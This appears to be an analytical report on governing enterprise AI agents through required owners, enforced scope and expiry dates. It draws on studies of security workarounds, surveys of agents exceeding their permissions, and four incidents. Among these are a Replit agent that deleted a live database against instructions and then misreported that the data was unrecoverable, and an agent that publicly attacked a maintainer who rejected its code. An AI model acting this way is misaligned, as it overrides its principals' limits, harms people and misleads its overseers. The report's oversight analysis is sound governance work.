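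But the stoppage would also have prevented October's bad entries, because it would have come before the tax codes changed. A mid-quarter expiry date would disrupt the accounts less but might also protect them less. If the terms had ended on 15 August and 15 November, the finance manager would have renewed the agent in August, and it would have posted bad entries until mid-November.

The company could keep the September date but soften the stoppage by having the agent hold its entries for someone in accounts to approve, much as npm is doing with staged publishing. The platform could also try this for one night in mid-September. The accounts team would find 60 entries waiting, learn that the agent existed and that its owner had gone, and have two weeks to choose a new owner.

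The new owner would still have to notice the wrong tax codes in October. She would have a better chance than anyone had under the old arrangement, because she would at least know which agent had posted the entries and how to stop it.

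## How people work around controls that slow them down

The invoice agent's new owner would have to renew it four times a year, on top of changing her passwords, encrypting her files and doing whatever else the company's security staff ask. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) argue that employees have limited effort for all these tasks combined, and that a company should manage that effort like any other budget.

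### The compliance budget

Beautement and colleagues asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their answers depended on the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on those they thought it had for the organisation. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. Seventeen interviews are enough to show that people reason this way, but not to estimate where that point lies for a whole workforce.

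According to Sasse's slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden people perceive matters more than the burden anyone could measure, and it accumulates from one task to the next. It also includes the delay to the interrupted work and the effort of restarting it, so the ten minutes per agent in the break-even calculation may be too low. Her list of burdens includes having to create four passwords a year for systems that people use only once or twice. Similarly, with three-month terms, the owner of an agent that prepares the annual accounts would renew it four times for each run.

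Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often rational. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack. He estimates that users who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would lose 164 times as much time as they lost to phishing. They also had little to gain financially, because banks usually refunded the stolen money.

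The same reasoning applies to an agent's owner. In the break-even calculation, the rule prevented 2.5 incidents a year per 1,000 agents. If each incident would have taken ten hours of the owner's time, the rule saves her an average of 1.5 minutes a year per agent, while the form and renewals take her ten minutes. The company still benefits, because it avoids $50 in losses for every $10 of her time, before counting wrongful stoppages, but she has an incentive to do as little as the platform will accept.

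Herley thought most security advice helped, but not enough to justify the effort. He was writing mostly about advice that people can ignore. If a platform requires an owner, a scope and an expiry date, nobody can run an agent there without them, so a reluctant owner is more likely to fill them in carelessly.

### Shadow security

Employees who break security rules may still care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies but didn't press anyone to admit to breaking them. All 118 employees understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

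Many employees broke the rules and took their own precautions instead, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted them. That felt responsible, but someone who found the stick could still have recovered the files.

The most common causes were delays and blocked work. Following the rules slowed down the main work of 47 employees, and 38 had found their own solutions because IT support or access requests took too long. Security controls had blocked the work of 53, and 43 of them had used unapproved methods instead. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts. In one case, a new team member used other people's logins until he received his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

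These counts don't show how common each practice was. The employees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and the researchers counted what they happened to mention, so some who shared logins may not have said so. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 interviews, also found that employees saw security as conflicting with productive work, but it seems to draw largely on the same interviews, so it adds little independent support.

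The finance manager faced a similar choice on 1 March. If IT needed four months to set up narrower ledger access, a rule requiring that access would have tempted her to give the agent her own password.

The interviews also suggest that employee reports could be an easy way to find orphaned agents. Nineteen employees were worried about how the company managed access, and one knew of five or six people who had left or changed jobs but still had a password. Colleagues may know about an orphaned agent long before the platform detects it. But eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the security concerns they raised, and people who expect to be ignored will probably stop reporting.

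### Barcodes on doorframes

Many hospitals have a check that is more like a run gate. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the doctor's order. If they don't match, or a barcode won't scan, the nurse can override the system and record a reason.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode checks on medication at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and examined computer logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

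Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or their own belts so they could scan them without going to the bedside. Others carried several patients' drugs at once, or recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. When a high-risk drug required a second nurse's confirmation, that nurse sometimes confirmed without looking. Staff also muted alarms to let patients sleep. Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of this and traced much of it to poor design, such as packages on which a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

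In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses. For 77% of these overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Only 35 of the nearly 32,000 overrides were recorded as cases where the standard procedure was slower or more difficult than another method. Yet Koppel and colleagues attribute most workarounds to efforts to save time. Nurses may not want to tell their employer that they skipped a safety check because it was slow, and people asked to justify an exception on an agent platform will probably be just as reluctant to give that reason.

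The override log also did not capture the most worrying workaround, which was to scan a copy of the patient's barcode on a doorframe. The computer then records a successful check, even though the patient may be in another room. Entering a colleague's name in the owner field would pass an agent platform's check in the same way.

The barcode systems still seem to have prevented many mistakes. In a later year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, nearly four per 1,000 checks. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies in which the technology reduced medication errors by 65% to 86%, but it also describes errors that workarounds caused. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients, so they couldn't say how much the workarounds reduced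 the benefit.

Barcode problems have persisted despite years of experience. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a then-recent observational study that found they were still widespread. The patient safety group ECRI included barcode workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

### Approving whatever the agent asks

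There is now direct evidence from people supervising AI agents. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before running many commands on a developer's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93% from the company.

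A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

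The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change, an automated check that replaces most of the requests. But the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that an employee with 80 agents to renew may check the later ones less carefully.

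Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they are also rarer than permission requests and describe work the user cares about. A renewal request should probably look more like a plan, with a short account of what the agent will do next quarter.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had essentially the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

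Experience seems to make people more permissive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who have used it for about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. Some of that trust may be justified, since these users have seen how the agent behaves. People who kept using it that long may also have been more trusting from the start.

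### What workarounds would do to an agent's record

The table shows five ways people might get around a rule requiring an owner, a scope and an expiry date. The last column applies to platforms that enforce scope and stop expired agents.

| Workaround | Similar behaviour elsewhere | What the record would show | Protection that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or copied entries | Patient barcodes on doorframes | A real employee and a purpose copied from another agent | Enforced scope and expiry |
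| One nominal owner for everything | A second nurse who confirms without looking | The same name on dozens of agents | Enforced scope, and expiry if the owner doesn't renew out of habit |
| Scope drawn too wide | Claude Code rules that allow almost any command | A vague purpose and broad permissions | Owner and expiry |
| Bulk renewal | Routine approval of permission requests | Many renewals within a minute | Enforced scope, and expiry after the owner leaves |
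| Moving to a tool without the check | GitHub users who stayed on older tokens | Nothing | Only the checks on other systems, such as the ledger |

If one person in the accounts team agrees to be the nominal owner of 40 agents and then resigns, all 40 need new owners in the same week. If the platform transfers them automatically, her manager becomes the owner of agents that even the previous owner didn't understand.

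Moving to another tool is the worst workaround for the company, because the others at least leave a record and a way to stop the agent. The finance manager might have built the invoice agent with an AI service the company hadn't approved and connected it to her mailbox herself.

Software can also bypass a check without anyone intending it. An administrator who wants to stop AI agents can disable agent identities, the accounts that Microsoft's sponsor rule covers. But Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that some of its own products might then fail or fall back to ordinary software accounts, which lack tracking and controls designed for agents. The sponsor rule wouldn't cover an agent on one of those accounts, so disabling agent identities could reduce the company's control over its agents.

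Microsoft doesn't say how often agents run under ordinary software accounts instead of agent identities. After disabling agent identities, a company can look for such agents by checking for new activity under ordinary software accounts. A ledger that blocked unlisted accounts would stop them.

### When people kept the control

People often follow a rule when doing so takes almost no effort. In the interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, 19 employees said they had behaved securely because it was easy or came with something else they had to do. One worked in a new wing without fixed desks, where staff couldn't leave papers out overnight because someone else might use the desk the next day.

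An owner field could build on the handover that already happens when an employee leaves. When the finance manager resigned, she presumably had to return her laptop and brief a colleague on her work. Covering her agents in that briefing would have taken a few minutes and informed the colleague most likely to need them.

An official exception can also keep people using the system. The nurses' overrides left a record, and one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures. If the system had blocked them instead, some nurses would probably have found a way to give the drug without it, and the managers might have learned much less about the batteries. A run gate could let an expired agent run for two more days if somebody gives a reason. The platform should limit how often anyone can use this exception, or it will become the normal way to renew.

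Exceptions can be inconvenient, though. One employee in the multinational had two company laptops, a locked one for everyday work and an unlocked one for installing technical software. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that someone who tires of carrying both may take only the less restricted one.

A better tool may work best. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who disliked approving every request but whose company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. He built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to a colleague for review, then abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode, which checks commands automatically and blocks the risky ones. He still reviews each request himself when the work affects other teams. This is one satisfied customer's case in the vendor's own publicity, so it shows only that such a switch can happen.

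The test with dangerous commands offers stronger support. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, while the testers refused 13.6%. It also suspends users' broadest permission rules while it is on, which narrows the agent's scope without anyone having to change a setting. A platform for office agents could similarly compare declared scope with logs automatically, which would leave owners more time for the few agents whose behaviour had changed.

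### Predicting and measuring workarounds in a trial

The studies suggest that people are more likely to work around a control when:

- another method is quicker and within reach;
- the control interrupts urgent work;
- it fails for reasons they can't fix, such as a dead battery or a slow IT department;
- it asks the same question very often;
- somebody else gets most of the benefit.

By these criteria, the scope field is the most likely to cause workarounds at the manufacturer, as long as narrow access requires a ticket and broad access doesn't. A pre-filled owner field takes almost no effort, so people have little reason to avoid it. Renewal should cause more workarounds among people who own many agents.

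A company could test these predictions by introducing the run gate for a random half of its teams, then comparing how many agents in each half have purposes copied word for word, how many agents each owner has, and how many agents have the widest permissions available. It could also record how long owners spend on each renewal. Five seconds is too short to review an agent, but a longer time doesn't prove that the owner reviewed it, because they may have been doing something else.

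The company could use Anthropic's method to test whether owners read what they approve, sending each owner one fake renewal request with an obvious problem, such as an invoice agent that now wants to change bank details. Approving the request would not affect any agent. If 200 owners took part and about 14% refused, the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points. The company should tell staff about the tests beforehand and promise not to punish anyone for the result. It should repeat the test after six months, because people may read their first renewal much more carefully than their tenth.

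Some workarounds will show up only if people talk about them. The multinational's staff spoke to researchers who had promised them anonymity, and might have told their own security department much less. Kirlappos and colleagues also warn against treating a lack of complaints as proof that a control works, because employees who have found a way around it have no reason to complain.

The company should also count automated activity in the ledger, whether it comes from an agent's account or an employee's. If teams that must name an owner, a scope and an expiry date register 30% fewer agents than other teams, they may have given up on agents they didn't need. But if the ledger receives as many entries from them at two in the morning as from the other teams, some of the missing agents are probably running under employees' own passwords.

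## What surveys and incidents say about unowned and over-permitted agents

Companies that sell software to control AI agents pay for most surveys about poorly controlled agents. The surveys still give a rough idea of how common unowned and over-permitted agents are, but the results depend heavily on who answered and the wording of the questions.

### Agents that exceed their scope

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, published one of the more detailed surveys in August 2026. Cequence, which sells security controls for agents, sponsored it. EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 71% worked for organisations based in North America.

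In the survey, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, made up of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material damage. Those two figures must be shares of everyone surveyed, because they add up to 65%. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) instead describes them as shares of the 65%, which would mean that only 19% of organisations had felt an effect. EMA didn't break the effects down by severity, so a brief disruption could count the same as a leaked customer database.

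The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, and only 8% of respondents said theirs never did. Many of the other respondents presumably didn't know. The chief executive of Zenity, a security vendor that paid for the survey and helped write the questions, called the problem routine for nine in ten organisations, which counts all of those other respondents as having had violations.

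EMA also found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited each agent to the access its task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without setting that limit. Some may have had good reason to be, because 38.1% gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically. Confidence is harder to justify at the nearly 11% of organisations that gave agents every permission of the person who deployed them.

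Those inherited permissions are probably far too broad. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analysed the permissions of 2.4 million workers, who used only 4% of them over 90 days. Oso has a commercial interest in the subject, but it measured actual use rather than opinions. A 90-day period misses year-end tasks, though these can hardly explain most of the unused 96%.

### Agents missing from the inventory

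EMA's report found that 47% of organisations can't reliably list all their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept an inventory by hand and 28.2% had only partial visibility, so the 47% includes organisations with manual lists. A manual list may work well for a company with ten agents, and more than 43% of the organisations had between six and 20. The 28.2% is a safer estimate of how many knew that some agents were missing from their records.

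Other vendors' surveys suggest less visibility. Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23% reported full visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Rubrik considered even that figure too high. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives and found that fewer than half of security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were. These results don't necessarily conflict with EMA's, because an automated inventory can miss agents that run outside the systems it searches.

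Abandoned pilots are one likely source of forgotten agents. EMA asked survey respondents what had happened to most of their organisations' agent pilots that never reached production. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisations had paused them indefinitely and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. News articles reported that 30% of pilots had been paused or abandoned, but TechInformed's account of the question shows that the figure is a share of respondents. EMA also reports that many pilots kept their credentials afterwards. An expiry date would help with this problem, but the percentages don't show how many such agents exist.

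### Named owners and unclear accountability

Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries in February and March 2026 for *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026). In the survey, 85% said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. At least 43% therefore reported that every agent had a named owner but did not say accountability was clear.

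That would be strong evidence that naming an owner isn't enough, but Ivanti's documents differ on what the survey asked. The press release describes the same 85% as having "AI policies or oversight mechanisms", a much weaker claim. The report and its executive summary both refer to owners, so the press release is more likely to be wrong. Ivanti also warns that people may be biased when they assess their own organisations.

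The Cloud Security Alliance found that defined ownership was far less common than Ivanti did. Only 15% of its respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had defined ownership, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. The difference may be partly because Ivanti asked IT staff about agents in their own departments, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance asked about whole organisations, where finance managers build agents too. An IT department could know who owns every agent it runs and still not know about the agents built in finance.

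Separate identities are also less common than company policies suggest. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 54.5% of EMA's respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% required one but enforced the rule inconsistently. Investigators also can't learn from a unique identity alone whom to contact about an agent.

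The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed another 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Agents used shared or generic accounts at 43% of organisations, their own identities at only 36%, and employees' identities at 31%. The categories overlap because many organisations used more than one method. Some respondents said no identifiable person was responsible for how agents got access.

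In *Agents Without Guardrails*, a post on Cequence's blog, Dasher (2026) argues that a customer-support agent with a valid identity could still issue hundreds of refunds. Cequence has a reason to play down identity, because its product checks agents' actions as they happen. Dasher is right about the limits of identity, but an enforced cap on refunds would also stop that agent.

Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a larger survey about AI more generally. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The article doesn't name a sponsor, though it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions". That answer combines several problems,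 so it can't show how many companies had lost track of what their agents could do. Separately, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, has less to gain from alarming answers because it doesn't sell agent software, though it does sell AI training and qualifications. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 20% of more than 3,400 professionals didn't know who would be ultimately responsible for AI at their organisation. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether there was a documented process for shutting one down. ISACA questioned its European respondents in February 2026.

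These answers concern AI systems in general, not just agents, and an auditor who doesn't know how to stop one may have a colleague who does. Still, a shutdown process is of little use to people who don't know about it, and the invoice agent's accounts team would have been in that position.

### Fewer incidents where access was narrower

None of these surveys appears to compare incidents at companies that do and don't enforce ownership. The closest comparison is by scope. Teleport (2026), which sells software for controlling access, commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Of the organisations that gave AI systems too much access, 76% had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges its task required.

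Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The overall incident rate was 59%, so if these two groups made up the whole sample, about 60 organisations had narrow access and about ten of them had an incident. Correcting a few misclassified organisations wouldn't close the gap.

But the companies that gave AI broad access may have differed from the others in other ways. Teleport also found incidents at 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence probably didn't cause the incidents. The confident organisations may have used more AI, giving them more chances for something to go wrong, and the same may be true of the companies with broad access. An incident can also change how a company answers the question about access, because companies often learn from an investigation that a system had too much.

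The difference was smaller for passwords and other long-lived credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* gives an incident rate of 67% for organisations that relied on them heavily and 47% for those that relied on them little. This supports short-lived credentials more than expiry dates for agents.

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and two thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Their organisations had averaged 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM defined an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. Of these incidents, 17%, or about nine per organisation, were severe, taking more than four hours to contain.

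IBM also reports 25% fewer incidents at organisations with controls built into their AI systems. These organisations had 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. If both figures compare the same groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. No single control is likely to have had that effect. The two groups probably used agents for different work or counted them differently, and IBM sells the kind of technology that the comparison favours.

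### Why a breakdown by owner might still mislead

Suppose two companies each have ten agent errors a year. One has attentive owners who notice eight of them, and the other has no owners and notices two. Because companies can only report the errors they notice, a survey would show four times as many incidents at the company with owners, making it look as though having owners led to more errors.

EMA could compare incidents at organisations that do and don't enforce unique identities, but with only 202 respondents, any difference smaller than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger survey that returned to the same companies could show whether incidents fell after a company began requiring owners. The UK government runs a cyber security survey of this kind alongside its annual one to identify what drives changes.

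The UK government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, uses a representative sample and wasn't produced by a company selling a product. It found that only 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its cyber security risks. The survey doesn't cover agents separately.

Its figures on cost are more useful here. Businesses that had suffered a breach or attack typically put the cost of their most disruptive one at £0. Among medium and large businesses, 95% put it at £10,000 (about $13,000) or less. In the calculation for agents, the break-even point was an average cost of $12,000 per incident, and the assumed average was $20,000.

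Most of the British incidents were phishing attempts, and a few very large losses can raise an average well above what most companies lose. An agent with write access to a ledger could also do more damage than a phishing email. But $20,000 now looks high for an ordinary agent error, which is another reason to reserve the full requirements for agents that can do serious harm.

### Four incidents

Individual incidents can show something the surveys can't, which is whether a particular owner, limit or date would have made a difference.

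In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into the email of some Microsoft employees, including senior leaders. By Microsoft's account, the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. It then took over an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to reach the mailboxes. This happened before companies used agents widely, but a forgotten application with too much access poses much the same problem as a forgotten agent.

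An enforced scope would have kept a test application away from corporate email, even after the attackers guessed the password. An expiry date would probably have shut the application down before they found it, if the rule covered existing applications and nobody had renewed this one out of habit. A current owner might also have shut it down, but only if something had prompted them to look.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores such records. Salesloft, Drift's parent company, said the attackers had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens on 20 August, about twelve days after the attackers began copying data.

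Better owner records might have helped customers clean up faster, but they wouldn't have protected the tokens. An expiry date would have helped companies that had stopped using Drift and left it connected, but not those still using it, which would have renewed. Narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could copy. Okta, also a Drift customer, said that the attackers tried to use its token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. That restricts where a token works rather than what it can do, but it shows how a limit enforced by the receiving system can protect a customer when its supplier is breached.

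In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin described the incident publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

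Neither an owner field nor a realistic expiry date would have helped, because the agent had been running for only days and its owner was watching it closely. The instruction to stop making changes declared a scope, but only an enforced scope, such as the separation Replit introduced afterwards, would have protected the database.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. Shambaugh wrote that he had no practical way to find out who was running the agent. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it was published.

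Of the four cases, this is the only one in which an accurate record of the agent's owner would clearly have mattered. Shambaugh could have asked that person to take the post down and stop the agent, and an operator whose name was on record might have supervised it better. Requiring approval for public posts could also have prevented the attack. But the operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no platform could insist on an owner before it ran. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, could have required one for the account. An outsider, or at least GitHub, would also have needed access to the owner's name, and a company's internal staff directory doesn't give them that.

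The table gives a judgment on each case. Nobody can rerun the incidents to check.

| Incident | True owner | Enforced scope | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test application | Might have prevented it | Would have prevented the email theft | Would probably have prevented it |
| Drift tokens | Might have shortened the clean-up | Would have reduced or prevented the theft | Would have changed nothing for active customers |
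| Replit database | Would have changed nothing | Would have prevented it | Would have changed nothing |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Would probably have shortened it | Could have prevented it | Would probably have changed nothing |

Enforced scope does best in all four cases, though this judgment benefits from hindsight. It is much easier to identify a permission an agent shouldn't have had after the agent has misused it than before. Lemkin's agent presumably needed to change databases to build his application, and the important limit was which database it could change.

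Public incident reports may make ownership look less useful than it is, because most of the detailed ones come from well-known companies where it is obvious whom to contact. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left test environments, and the responsible company was known in each case. An invoice agent that posts wrong tax codes for a month is unlikely to make the news, even though the accounts team may spend most of that month looking for someone who understands the agent.

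A company could correct for this by asking the same questions about its own incidents, including the minor ones. Someone other than the agent's owner should answer them, and the company should record how long people took to find that owner. At IBM's average of 54 incidents a year, a single company would soon have a larger sample than the one used here.

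## What vendors gain and lose by adding a check

A company choosing an agent platform can see in a half-hour demonstration how quickly the product builds an invoice agent, but not how many of its agents will lack an owner eighteen months later. A vendor that requires a form for every new agent therefore slows down the setup that helps sell its product, in return for an improvement that buyers can't check when they choose.

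### Why vendors put growth before safety

Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching products is expensive, so the first company to sign up customers tends to keep them. In the 2001 essay *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that this makes it rational to release a product early and get its security right two versions later. Vendors also need outside developers to build on their platforms, and Anderson thought compulsory security "would subtract value" because it makes the developers' work harder. Agent platforms depend on builders in the same way, since each agent the finance manager builds gives her employer another reason to keep paying for the platform.

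Buyers don't correct this, because they can't tell safe software from unsafe software. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, uses an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls to about $1,000 and only bad cars sell. A vendor that spends money on safety is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because buyers won't pay more for safety they can't detect.

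This applies only partly to a run gate. A buyer with a trial account can test whether the platform refuses to run an agent without an owner, but can't observe whether owners will know anything about their agents a year later.

It also matters who pays when something goes wrong. Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. When the invoice agent posts bad entries, the manufacturer pays to correct them and the vendor still collects its subscription fee.

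But the harm falls mostly on the vendor's own customer, who can complain or leave. Anderson contrasted this kind of risk with attacks that criminals launch from other people's computers. He thought a person might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 for software to stop that computer from attacking Amazon. A company has a reason to pay for control over its own agents, so vendors should be able to sell that control.

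### A two-vendor example

As an illustration, suppose two vendors have 100 customers each, and each customer is worth $100,000 a year. A run gate would save a vendor $10,000 per customer in support and clean-up costs. But if only one vendor has the gate, 30 of its customers move to the rival to avoid the extra work. The table shows what one vendor earns, depending on whether each vendor adds the gate.

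| | Rival has no run gate | Rival has a run gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor has no run gate | $10 million | $13 million |
| Vendor adds a run gate | $7.7 million | $11 million |

Each vendor earns more without the gate, whether or not its rival adds it, and earns the most when only the rival does. So neither vendor adds it, although each would earn $1 million more if both did.

Whether the vendor gains from adding the check depends on how many customers it drives away. If only nine left instead of 30, the vendor would earn slightly more with the check, even if its rival never added one. A pre-filled owner field probably drives away almost nobody. A compulsory expiry date is riskier, as GitHub found when developers kept using older tokens to avoid setting one.

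A vendor can also sell the check as an optional extra. That way, no customers leave because of it, and the vendor earns money from those who want it. The customers who don't buy it are presumably the least worried about orphaned agents, though some of them should be more worried.

Unlike vendors, customers don't have to wait for each other. Anderson and Moore point out that some security technologies spread only once many organisations use them, while others, such as the secure remote-login protocol SSH, spread one company at a time because each company benefited on its own. Agent records are like SSH because the manufacturer can use them to find its own agents' owners even if no other company keeps them.

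### Microsoft's free check and its paid controls

Microsoft requires agents to have a sponsor, even though some rival products don't require one. Entra usually fills in the sponsor automatically, so the builder does no extra work. Microsoft charges for many of the tools that act on the sponsor record.

Microsoft sells these controls as Agent 365. In June 2026, it listed Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, or as part of a larger package, Microsoft 365 E7, at $99. Enterprise customers buying Agent 365 separately also needed either a paid Microsoft 365 E5 subscription or two of Microsoft's security packages. Microsoft's licensing FAQ (2026) still listed E7 at $99 on 27 July.

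The table sorts the functions most relevant to the three fields. The inactivity policy comes from Microsoft's October changes, and the rest come from the June list.

| Field | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Requires an Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Agent identity, register of agents, reassigning an agent by hand | Identity governance |
| Scope | Blocking an agent, choosing who may use it | Controls on an agent's tools, Conditional Access for agents |
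| Expiry | Deleting an agent by hand, preview policy for inactive agents | Lifecycle management and automatic actions |

A company that pays nothing extra can find out who owns an agent, and an administrator can block it. The company has to pay to limit the agent's tools through Agent 365, to automate the agent's retirement, or to use Conditional Access, which could help it build something close to a run gate. The free tier would have helped the accounts team in October once they knew which agent to look for, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent for them.

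The licence could cost more than the rule saves. In the earlier break-even calculation, a company with 1,000 new agents a year gained $20,000. At $180 per person per year, licences for 112 people would use up that gain. This comparison understates the licence's value, because Agent 365 also detects attacks and protects data, which a company may want anyway.

Microsoft charges by the person, which rewards customers for naming fewer sponsors. Anyone who sponsors an agent that uses the paid functions needs a licence, but one licensed sponsor can look after many agents, with no fixed limit. Licences for 20 employees who each sponsor one overnight agent cost $3,600 a year, but if one employee sponsors all 20 agents, the cost falls to $180. The saving would be smaller if other staff use the agents, since they need licences too. Microsoft forbids customers to pool services to buy fewer licences,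 yet it explicitly allows a single sponsor for a whole fleet. A finance director trying to cut costs could therefore create the kind of nominal owner that the rule is meant to avoid.

Microsoft could fix this by exempting people who only sponsor an agent. The lost revenue might be small, because Microsoft recommends licences for everyone who uses, manages or sponsors the agents.

### Governance as a product

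Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The register can import agents from other platforms and also lists Microsoft's own, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents employees built or how many have attentive sponsors. Microsoft names "who owns each agent" among the questions this growth raises.

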